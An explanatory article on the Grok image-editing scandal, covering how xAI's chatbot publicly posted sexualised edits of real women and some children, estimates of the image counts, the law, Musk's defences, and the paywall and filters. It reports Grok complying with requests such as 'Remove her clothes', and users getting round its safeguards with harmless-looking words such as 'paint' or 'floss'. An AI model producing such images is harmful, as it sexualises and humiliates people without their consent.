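# Elon Musk's and xAI's defences and restrictions of Grok image editing

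## What Grok's image editing did and why it caused an outcry

Grok is a chatbot released in November 2023 by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It is part of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controls. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses. Many of the altered images appeared publicly under the posts of the people they showed. Musk responded to the protests by accusing critics of wanting censorship and holding users responsible. The companies first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then blocked some edits of real people.

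X Corp., which runs X, and xAI have had a common parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., since March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX became that holding company's direct parent on 2 February 2026. These details come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which presents the findings of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law for businesses and is the fullest official description of how the image tools worked. xAI still had that name at the time of the outcry. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October Musk said that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). By 22 October the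 company was calling itself SpaceX Super Intelligence in announcements such as *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (SpaceXSI, 2026).

### The routes to Grok

People could use Grok to make or alter images in four ways, which differed in who ran them and who could see the results.

The most conspicuous was the Grok account, @Grok, which xAI operates on X. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the account is "in many ways" like any other user account on X. A user tags it in a thread and types an instruction, and it posts the image as a reply that anyone who can read the thread can see. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) pointed out that this automatic publication set Grok apart from other chatbots. Publishing the images this way also let strangers edit each other's pictures in public. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a study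 for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, including questions; at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

Grok in X is a chatbot that X Corp. provides inside the social network. Standalone Grok is a separate app and website, grok.com, which xAI runs and people can use without X. Other people can see an image made there only if the user shares its web address, but Google had still indexed some of the website's material, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. The magazine Wired examined that material and judged it worse than what was appearing on X.

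The last route used both X and standalone Grok. X placed an "Edit image" button on pictures in its feed, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it sent the user to standalone Grok to edit the picture, and the user could then download the result or post it on X. Because the editing happened on xAI's website, restricting the Grok account alone would not affect this route.

### From image generation to the "Edit image" button

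xAI added image generation to Grok in August 2024, at first only inside X and using another company's model. In December 2024 it replaced that model with its own, Aurora, and also offered it on standalone Grok. In March 2025 the Grok account on X began producing images from written descriptions. About a month later it could also edit existing pictures, so one user could publicly alter another's photograph with a single reply.

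In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine on all these services. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the new model was better at preserving the face from the source picture. This improved ordinary editing, but it also made deepfakes, synthetic images that appear to show a real person, more convincing.

The "Edit image" button launched on 23–24 December. The companies say "adversarial users" then began using harmless-looking words to get round the safeguards. By their account, they learned of this on 28 December and began investigating that day. X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that it also started its crisis protocol on 28 December. An apology for a sexualised image of two young girls appeared on the Grok account the same day.

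Edits that put women into bikinis or lingerie had surfaced as early as May 2025. X Corp. and xAI had done little to anticipate large-scale misuse. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora but did not extend that assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but never the Grok account specifically, which it considered merely another way to access existing services. The commissioner disagreed, because an image posted directly to a public thread does a different kind of harm from one that only its maker sees.

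Grok's image output rose steeply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, puts the Grok account's output at 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase.

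### How many images

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, produced the first widely quoted figure. Over 24 hours on 5–6 January, Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour from the Grok account that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" (digitally undressing someone). Five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article. The article does not define "suggestive".

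The New York Times used a fuller method, running two AI models over 525,000 images that the Grok account had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women in the images, the other classified images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, probably showed sexualised women, and called the estimate conservative.

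The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that the Grok account posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images the account posted in that period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. Of these, 101 appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 across all the images posted.

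| Estimate | What it counted | Period | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in The Star | Suggestive or nudifying images | 24 hours, 5–6 January | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 9 days, 31 December–8 January | 1.8 million | about 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of women, men and children | 11 days, 29 December–8 January | 3 million | about 11,400 |

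The two larger totals differ partly because the Times counted only women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample. If the same share held in the Center's three million images, about 2.4 million would show women, still well above the Times's 1.8 million. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each group defined a sexualized image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the Center included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so a plain bikini was enough. The two extra days make little difference, since the Center's overall count of images is only about 200,000 higher than the newspaper's.

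Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the Times total. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applied to the same day, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times total averages more than 20,000 an hour. Either Grok posted fewer images than usual on 5–6 January or, more likely, Oh's collection missed many of them.

The Center's random sample was large enough to keep chance error small, at about 30,000 images either way on the three million and about 4,500 on the figure for children. Mistakes by the sorting tool and the question of consent are larger concerns. The Center did not look at the instructions behind the images, so its total of sexualised images mixes edits of real photographs with pictures that Grok made from text alone, and it does not measure how many people Grok undressed against their will. The Center is also a longtime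 opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times reached an estimate of the same order of magnitude with a different method and a stricter count.

Bouchaud's study is a rougher check on the Center's figure for children. People who looked 18 or younger appeared in 2% of its 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, but most of those images were not sexualised. A manual review found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5% for a somewhat later period. Both figures rely on guessing age from appearance.

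All these numbers cover the Grok account alone, because only its images were public by default. Nobody outside the companies could count what people made in Grok in X or on standalone Grok. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of harmful images, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one for standalone Grok. X Corp. said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

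Much of the harm to the people pictured came from the images being public. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to edit a photograph of her taken in a bar. They had removed her boyfriend and put her first in a bikini, then in even less clothing. She and her friends reported the images and got no answer. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. A costume performer said that neither posting a notice refusing consent nor trying to block the Grok account had worked. The Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

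### What the law covers

Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material means sexual images of minors, and in many legal systems it includes AI-generated images. The exact definitions vary by country, and an edit that puts someone in a bikini can fall outside both.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime in certain circumstances to knowingly publish an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person, or a "digital forgery", which the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes as an intimate visual depiction created or altered with AI. The depiction must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipples, sexually explicit conduct, or bodily fluids in certain contexts. Lawyers and congressional staff told CyberScoop that the act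 clearly covers nudes and sexualised depictions of minors, but may not cover a picture of an adult in a bikini. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, went further in Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*, saying that many of the skimpier bikini images could be illegal. She said people should ask for their removal, since the law gives platforms a reason to take doubtful material down. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that the act requires.

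British law covers somewhat more, because its definition of an intimate image includes underwear as well as nudity. But Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who has helped draft legislation on pornographic deepfakes, warned in Big Issue that some of the Grok images might not be covered. Sharing intimate images without consent was already an offence in Britain. Parliament had also made it an offence to request that such an image be created, but that provision was not yet in force when the Grok images began to spread.

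The threshold is lower in practice for children, but age alone is not enough to meet it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later demanded that xAI stop producing images of anyone who is or appears to be under 18 "engaging in or simulating sexual conduct" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Under that wording, an image of a child in swimwear would not be covered unless something in the pose or setting was sexual.

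Under privacy law, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treated any generated image of an identifiable person as that person's personal information, whether or not what it shows is real, and held that using it for a sexualised deepfake requires express consent. The amount of clothing matters much less under that approach than under the criminal definitions, where it can decide the case. A promise to act against "illegal" images therefore covers fewer pictures than people were complaining about.

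### The pressure of early January

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January. On 5 January Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said of Grok's sexually explicit "Spicy Mode": "This is not spicy. This is illegal." The same day Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. By that deadline, the prime minister was refusing to rule out a ban on X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of illegal content, kept such content from UK users and removed it quickly (Ofcom, 2026). X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom was still considering whether there was also a case against xAI, as Grok's provider, under the same law. On 14 January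 Bonta opened an investigation into xAI in California, which *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* (Miller, 2026) describes as the first by a US state.

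## Musk's defences: that critics want censorship and that users are responsible

When journalists asked xAI about the images in early January, its only response at first was an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, an Associated Press report (Kurtenbach, 2026). The reply did not identify any lie. *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Fortune still received it on 12 January. By then X Corp. had been running its crisis protocol over the images for two weeks.

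Musk's early posts were jokes. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reports that he answered a picture of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini with "Kind hot ngl" (not gonna lie). When Grok, at his request, put his head on a bikini-clad version of a well-known photograph of Ben Affleck, he wrote "perfect". Neither post was an instance of the abuse, since one picture showed a rocket and Musk had agreed to the other, but both advertised the function to a very large audience while strangers were using it on women who had not agreed.

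### The charge of censorship

The argument about free speech began in Britain. On 8 January Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images "disgraceful" and "unlawful" on Greatest Hits Radio and said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", as JOE (2026) reported. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall then said she would back Ofcom if it decided to block X.

*Labour 'wants any excuse for censorship' says Elon Musk* (Saunders, 2026) reports that an X user posted a side-by-side comparison of images from different AI tools and complained that the government was threatening X but "won't say a word about ChatGPT and Gemini". By the early hours of 10 January, Musk had replied, "They want any excuse for censorship." He then responded to a chart that ranked Britain first for arrests over online posts by asking, "Why is the UK government so fascist?" He also reposted AI images of Starmer in a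 bikini.

Musk never set the argument out in full, but his posts and the ones he endorsed amount to a claim that ministers are using the pictures as a pretext to control what people say on X. The claimed evidence is that the government is threatening to shut down X but not other AI tools that make the same pictures.

The threat was real but more conditional than Musk implied. Ofcom must ask a court to block a site, and Kendall described the power as one for services that refuse to comply with British law.

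The comparison with other tools is the weakest part of Musk's defence. City AM's *Musk hits out at 'fascist' UK* (2026), a Press Association report, says the claims Musk pointed to concerned "non-sexualised images of women in bikinis". But the complaints about Grok concerned real women and children, and Kendall told Parliament of women shown tied up and gagged, bruised or covered in blood. Rival chatbots refused comparable requests when Reuters tested them, and none had an account that posted the results under the victim's own photograph.

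The complaint had some merit. British online safety law covered some chatbots and not others, so Ofcom could not have pursued every AI company on the same terms. Kendall conceded the gap in the Commons on 12 January and said she wanted to close it. The ban she announced on tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images was not limited to Grok. In February the government said it would hold all chatbot providers responsible for illegal content, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026).

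Some defences of X questioned its critics' motives. *Starmer would use any excuse to ban X* (Myers, 2026), a column in the online magazine Spiked, argued that Starmer loathes X and must have been delighted to find a reason to act against it. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called the affair "a political war against Elon Musk and free speech". She threatened legislation to sanction both Starmer and Britain if he banned X, citing the tariffs, visa revocations and sanctions that followed Brazil's dispute with the platform. She also said that Grok's failures were technical bugs of the kind new technology always has, and that X fixes them promptly. Musk shared her post. According to The Independent's *US official warns UK against 'Russia-style' ban on X over AI-generated images* (2026), Sarah Rogers, the US State Department's under-secretary for public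 diplomacy, wrote that Britain was considering a "Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images".

Starmer may well dislike X, but that does not make him wrong about what Grok does, and the arrest figures Musk cited have no bearing on Grok. Ministers looking for an excuse to close X would also have had little reason to give it a chance to fix the problem, as the government did. Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, said that X need not wait for Ofcom and could "choose to act sooner". When xAI announced new limits two days later, the government welcomed them, although Ofcom kept its investigation open.

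American politicians did not divide neatly along these lines either. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that US Vice President JD Vance, a frequent critic of European online rules, had agreed with him that the manipulated images were "entirely unacceptable". This is Lammy's account of a private meeting, but it is on record that President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, as Kendall reminded the opposition. Starmer's spokesperson, asked whether the threats to block X were an attack on free speech, said, "I don't accept that at all."

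### Blocking a platform and restricting a tool

Musk used the word "censorship" for two measures with very different effects on speech. Blocking X would cut people off from everything on it, nearly all of which is unrelated to Grok. Kendall said X had 19 million British users and that more than a quarter of them called it their main source of news. She gave these figures to explain why the government had not left X, but they are an equally good argument against a ban.

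The Conservative shadow technology secretary made that case better than Musk did, in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Social Media* (2026). She said that traffickers, paedophiles and fraudsters had always misused the internet, yet no government had proposed blocking TikTok, Google or Facebook wholesale in response. X can uncover scandals and carry ideas that people dislike, she argued, which is why Iran's rulers turn to shutdowns when they face protests. She wanted enforcement to be credible but also proportionate. Kendall replied that she had only described a backstop power, for the most serious cases, in a law that the Conservatives themselves had passed. This makes a ban less likely, but a ban would still do as much harm to lawful speech. Some MPs did want one, and the Liberal Democrats called on Ofcom to restrict access immediately.

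The same shadow minister backed Ofcom in acting against AI tools that generate illegal content, and the government on nudification tools. This is not a contradiction, because stopping Grok from undressing people only takes away a service that makes one kind of picture. Users can still write or post whatever they could before, including criticism of Starmer.

Kendall's view was that non-consensual intimate images "are not freedom of speech—they are abuse". That answers the censorship charge for illegal images, but the charge is harder to answer for pictures that are degrading without being criminal, which the shadow minister called "a legal grey area". Musk's choice of Starmer in a bikini is probably the best example for his side, since ridiculing a prime minister is political expression and a rule against all such edits of real people would stop it too. The loss seems small, because satirists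 have plenty of other ways to ridicule politicians. A company that declines to draw a picture is also not a censor in the usual sense, although this is less clear when it declines under threat of a fine.

The speech of the people in the pictures was also at stake. Kendall said that she did not want women "bullied or harassed off any platform". Daisy Dixon, whom Grok users had repeatedly undressed in images, said that talk of censorship "just deflects from the issue at hand", in remarks carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech in the age of AI* (2026), a statement by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, contrasted Grok with a real case of censorship, Iran's internet blackout, and called the Grok affair "entirely about public safety". That is a fair description of the demand that Grok stop making the images, but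 "entirely" is too strong because ministers had also raised the possibility of blocking a whole social network.

### The claim that users are responsible

Musk's other defence, that users are responsible, came a week earlier. On 3 January, an X user called DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", since the person holding the pen decides what it writes. Musk replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported the exchange, which took place a day after India's technology ministry reprimanded X over Grok's images.

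X's safety team made the same statement that day, extended it to anyone "prompting" Grok, and added that X removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the team for offering no apology for what Grok could do and no plan to change it. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

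There are good reasons to hold users responsible. The user picks the victim, supplies or points to the photograph and types the request, and without those choices there is no image. The user is also the one who knows whether the person in the picture agreed. Criminal law also holds users responsible. The British offence of creating or requesting such images applies to individuals, and on 12 January Kendall said that anyone who committed it should expect to face "the full extent of the law".

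Unlike a pen, however, Grok can refuse, and xAI decides when it does. xAI also chose to let users edit photographs of strangers, and it runs the account that published the results. Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in Tech Policy Press that anyone could browse them by opening Grok's profile. One plaintiff in a proposed class action in San José says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and posted the result, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse*. Musk promised to treat people who prompt Grok for such pictures like people who upload them, but in threads like hers, the account that uploaded the picture belonged to xAI.

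Musk's critics mostly accepted that users were at fault but denied that this excused xAI. Kendall blamed both users and the company, saying that responsibility did "not just lie with individuals".

His warning also applied only to "illegal" content, so users who put adult strangers in bikinis may have had nothing to fear from it.

### "Literally zero"

On 14 January Musk wrote that he did not know of "any naked underage images generated by Grok", adding "Literally zero." In the rest of the post, which TechRadar reproduced, he again held users responsible. He wrote that Grok does not "spontaneously generate images" but makes them "only according to user requests", and that it "will refuse to produce anything illegal" because its operating principle is to obey the laws of "any given country or state". He said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce something unexpected,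 and that when this happens "we fix the bug immediately".

The denial leaves out adults, who were most of the people pictured, and children whom Grok had sexualised without showing them naked. On 28 December, the Grok account had apologised for one such non-nude sexualised picture, of girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. The denial is also hard to disprove because it is about what Musk knew.

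TechRadar objected that Musk was denying a charge nobody had made, which is slightly too generous to him. Two days earlier, Kendall had told Parliament that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, had reported "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11, including topless girls. Musk may not have seen her statement, but it was public and came from a minister of the country he had been arguing with all week.

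The claims about refusals and immediate bug fixes are less well supported. Six months later, xAI told a federal court that a user had made child sexual abuse material with Grok. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies took more than ten days after starting their crisis protocol to introduce technical measures.

"Adversarial hacking" describes some of the misuse, such as requests that used the words "paint" or "floss" to get past the safeguards. Other users asked openly. The plaintiffs in San José say that users typed instructions like "Remove her clothes", and The Daily Beast described a user who asked for "erotically placed" tentacles around a stranger in a selfie, a request Grok complied with.

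### The argument before Canada's privacy commissioner

The defence had its fullest formal test in Canada, where privacy law requires consent. X Corp. and xAI acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent from the people in the images, but argued that they did not need one because "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate.

X Corp. said that when someone instructs the Grok account, any use of personal information is "initiated and determined by the user". xAI went further and said that generating the image should count as the user's own collection or use of information. Both added that the law's consent requirement did not apply because users' purposes were "personal" and "artistic".

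The commissioner rejected this in June 2026, citing the companies' own policies. xAI's privacy policy states that it collects users' prompts, uploaded images and Grok's outputs to provide its service, and X Corp.'s policy states that it collects posts and interactions. Users supply the request and often the photograph, but the companies gather that material and process it with a tool they built, host and offer commercially. A user's personal or artistic purpose does not turn a company's commercial activity into a private one. The companies were therefore accountable for the content and had to ensure there was valid consent.

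The commissioner's second finding is more specific to Grok than the first, which might seem to apply to any online photo editor. The law also requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and on this point the companies said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image tool, but not one that could make such images of identifiable people without their consent. The commissioner also accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X. But the companies had created that difficulty by their own decisions about what to build and how to release it, so it could not excuse them.

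Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that AI developers cannot escape privacy obligations by presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, and that they must plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The decision is about privacy and does not determine criminal guilt or damages owed to victims. X Corp. and xAI told the commissioner that they disagreed with it.

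### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

xAI took its argument to court on 14 July 2026, when it sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man whom South Carolina police had arrested earlier that year, along with three others, on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own system had produced. The 12-page complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January post about consequences, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

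xAI alleges that Harwood got round Grok's safeguards to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones without the subjects' knowledge, and that some of the results were child sexual abuse material. The legal claim is breach of contract. xAI's terms forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children, and they contain an indemnity clause, under which a user must cover xAI's costs, including lawyers' fees, if someone sues the company over what that user made. xAI wants damages of an unspecified amount and a permanent injunction. There was no reported ruling by early December.

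The indemnity claim matters most for the question of responsibility. If the court enforces the claim, a victim could still sue xAI, but xAI could require the user to reimburse the company. Few users could pay a large judgment, so enforcement would help xAI's argument that users are responsible more than it would help its finances.

Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* is a telling criticism because its author has long held that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. He nonetheless objected that the complaint leaves out xAI's role in building the tool and Musk's role in promoting it. He found no sign that Harwood's victims had sued xAI, which made the purpose of the indemnity claim unclear. He also noted that the contract theory would let xAI sue over any breach of its terms, criminal or not.

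xAI has used those terms against a person in the pictures as well. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by bringing the case in New York, and her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The case is before Reed O'Connor, the judge who also has the Harwood suit. In San José, xAI has asked the court to move the proposed class action to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings.

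### Suspensions, reports and arrests

X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that it had suspended users for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, but the published findings don't include how many. In the Harwood complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, leading to at least 244 arrests.

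That is serious enforcement, so Musk's warning was not empty. There was about one known arrest for every 300 reports, though investigations take time and several reports may concern one person. The figures are less informative about the abuse that caused the outcry, because the center deals with child exploitation and its reports do not cover the undressing of adult women. xAI did not say how many of the suspensions were for that.

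The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Techdirt quotes a lawsuit in which a girl from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph taken when she was 11. According to the suit, xAI sent a report in February but included only the original photograph. It allegedly did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the internet address data that would have helped identify the stepfather.

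xAI, by now called SpaceXSI, returned to the theme on 23 November, when Virginia and Oregon sued it and other Musk companies. It said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that people who try to make such material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law", as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI chatbot Grok*, reported for the Associated Press. The tone had changed a great deal since "Legacy Media Lies". The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had no place on X or in Grok. An adult whom Grok had put in a bikini would still have to argue about the word "explicit".

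## Limiting image generation to paying subscribers

X and xAI first restricted who could use the tool five days after Musk warned users about consequences. On the night of Thursday 8 January, people without a subscription who tagged the Grok account and asked for a picture began to receive this reply: "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." It was followed by an invitation to subscribe, which cost $8 a month according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that X had until then offered the features free with daily limits.

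The paywall seemed to apply only to requests that tagged Grok in a public post, which would leave Grok in X free. Gold's CNN report, *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, found that any user could still click the "Edit image" button on a picture in X, and that standalone Grok still made images and videos for free.

| Route | Before 8 January | From 9 January |
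|---|---|---|
| Tagging the Grok account | Free, with daily limits | Paying subscribers only |
| Grok in X | Free, with daily limits | Apparently still free |
| "Edit image" button | Free | Free |
| Standalone Grok | Free | Free |

The paywall applied to harmless images as well as abusive ones on the one route it covered. A request for an image of a tree got the same message as a request for an abusive image, according to WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*.

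### Reports of a complete paywall

Neither X nor xAI confirmed the change when WIRED asked. X told Fortune it was "looking into" the new restrictions, and xAI sent its usual automatic reply. Reporters had only a stock message from Grok's account, which mentioned no exceptions.

Several outlets treated the message as company policy. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, cited "repeated posts from Grok's official account" and reported that only users who gave full account and payment details could now use the feature. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quoted the message and concluded that the vast majority of users had lost access. Agence Europe's *X’s restricting Grok AI to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue* also described a tool that only premium users could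 now use. All three overstated the restriction. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* correctly reported that people could still have Grok edit an image in X without paying.

Kendall repeated the mistake in the Commons on 12 January, saying that X had "limited the image creation function to paid subscribers". This made X look stricter than it was, but also greedier, because critics were attacking it for charging for a feature that was still mostly free.

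### Whether a paywall protects anyone

X did not give a reason until 14 January, when it called the paywall an "extra layer of protection", according to a news agency text carried by LexisNexis. The case for the paywall as a safeguard is that fewer people could make the images, those who did would have given payment details that might identify them, and fewer of the images would appear in public.

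The paywall probably reduced the number of images the Grok account generated. Verified users, whose status comes with a paid subscription, made 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). If nobody had subscribed in order to continue, and paying users had carried on as before, output would have fallen by nearly four-fifths. But 22% of the 4.4 million images that the New York Times counted over nine days is still about 970,000, three times what all users had generated in the nine days before Musk's bikini post. Users who didn't subscribe could use standalone Grok instead.

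The claim that payment makes offenders identifiable is the weaker part of the case. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that he found it unpersuasive because people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also called the logic "reactive", because payment details help to find an offender only after the image exists and do not limit the model. Ashley St. Clair similarly said the change left victims to report the abuse and the police to spend resources tracing the people responsible.

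Ajder's first point is probably too strong for casual users. Someone who requests an edit of a stranger's photograph as a joke is unlikely to set up a false identity and a disposable card first, and a real card would help the police identify them. But many people made these images after identifying themselves to X in this way. St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her were verified, and AI Forensics' 22% figure suggests that there were many such users. Having a name on file also does little to deter people from making pictures that may be legal, as many of the bikini edits of adults may have been.

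xAI had relied on a similar idea before the outcry. Its privacy assessment of Grok described a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in, which was meant to tie misuse to an account that xAI could shut. With its existing safeguards, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada observed that xAI had not considered that large numbers of users might make them. Everyone who tagged the Grok account in January was by definition logged in to X.

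The best argument for the paywall is that X applied it to the Grok account, which published its results automatically and where the Canadian commissioner found that most of the trouble had occurred. Restricting that route first made sense even if the others stayed open for a while. But paying users' images still appeared in public threads, as 404 Media pointed out, and a non-payer could edit a picture with the button, download it and post it on X. The extra steps might have discouraged some people, and the picture would have appeared under the user's own name instead of Grok's.

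### The charge of selling abuse

The British government reacted within hours. The UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), issued on 9 January, quotes Kendall as saying it was "an insult and totally unacceptable for Grok to still allow this" for anyone "willing to pay for it". She wanted Ofcom to give an update on its next steps "in days not weeks". The prime minister's spokesperson said the move turned a tool for creating unlawful images into "a premium service". In remarks carried by The Independent, the spokesperson added that it was "not a solution" and was "insulting the victims of misogyny and sexual violence". The spokesperson compared X to a media company that had unlawful images on its town-centre billboards, and said such a company would remove them at once or face a public backlash. In the Commons three days later,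 Kendall said the change did "not go anywhere near far enough" and was "monetising abuse".

Others also criticised the paywall as a way to profit from abuse. St. Clair called it "a money grab". The domestic abuse charity Refuge wanted the government to intervene where platforms let abuse persist "or worse, profit from it", and an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) said non-consensual sexual images had become "a kind of premium or deluxe service". AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, however, said, "This doesn't change our fundamental issue, paid subscription or non-paid subscription," in Free Malaysia Today's *Musk’s Grok under fire over sexualised images despite new limits* (2026). He wanted platforms to design their systems so that they could not generate illegal images.

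There were grounds to suspect that X would rather charge for the tool than limit what it could do. The refusal also promoted subscriptions, and Gold reports that Musk and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had boasted at the height of the controversy of some of the site's highest engagement ever. CNN had reported that Musk complained about Grok Imagine's guardrails at an xAI meeting in the weeks before, and that three senior members of xAI's safety team left in the same period.

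But on the same day, xAI also limited what the Grok account would generate, without announcing it. The company later told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January it had stopped the account from answering requests that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, including attempts to get round the safeguards. If this filter worked, paying subscribers could no longer use Grok to undress people in public threads. However, 404 Media reported that paying users could still make such requests by tagging Grok. Either the filter missed some of them or the article reflected what the account had done earlier.

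The filter weakens the charge that X was selling abuse, at least as a claim about what the companies intended on that route. Critics were not careless to make the charge, since they could see a payment link but not the filter, and xAI answered questions with an insult. The filter also makes the paywall harder to justify as an emergency measure, because the company evidently had a way to refuse abusive requests directly. The remaining argument for the paywall is that it adds a second layer of protection, since filters fail and fewer users means fewer people looking for the gaps.

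### What happened to the images

AI Forensics found that 53% of the 20,000 images it collected from the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January, before the restriction, showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, after the restriction, the share had fallen below 10%. Much of the fall probably came after 6 January, because Genevieve Oh found that most of the account's images on 5–6 January were still sexualised. Oh used a different definition, so the comparison is better evidence of the drop's timing than of its size.

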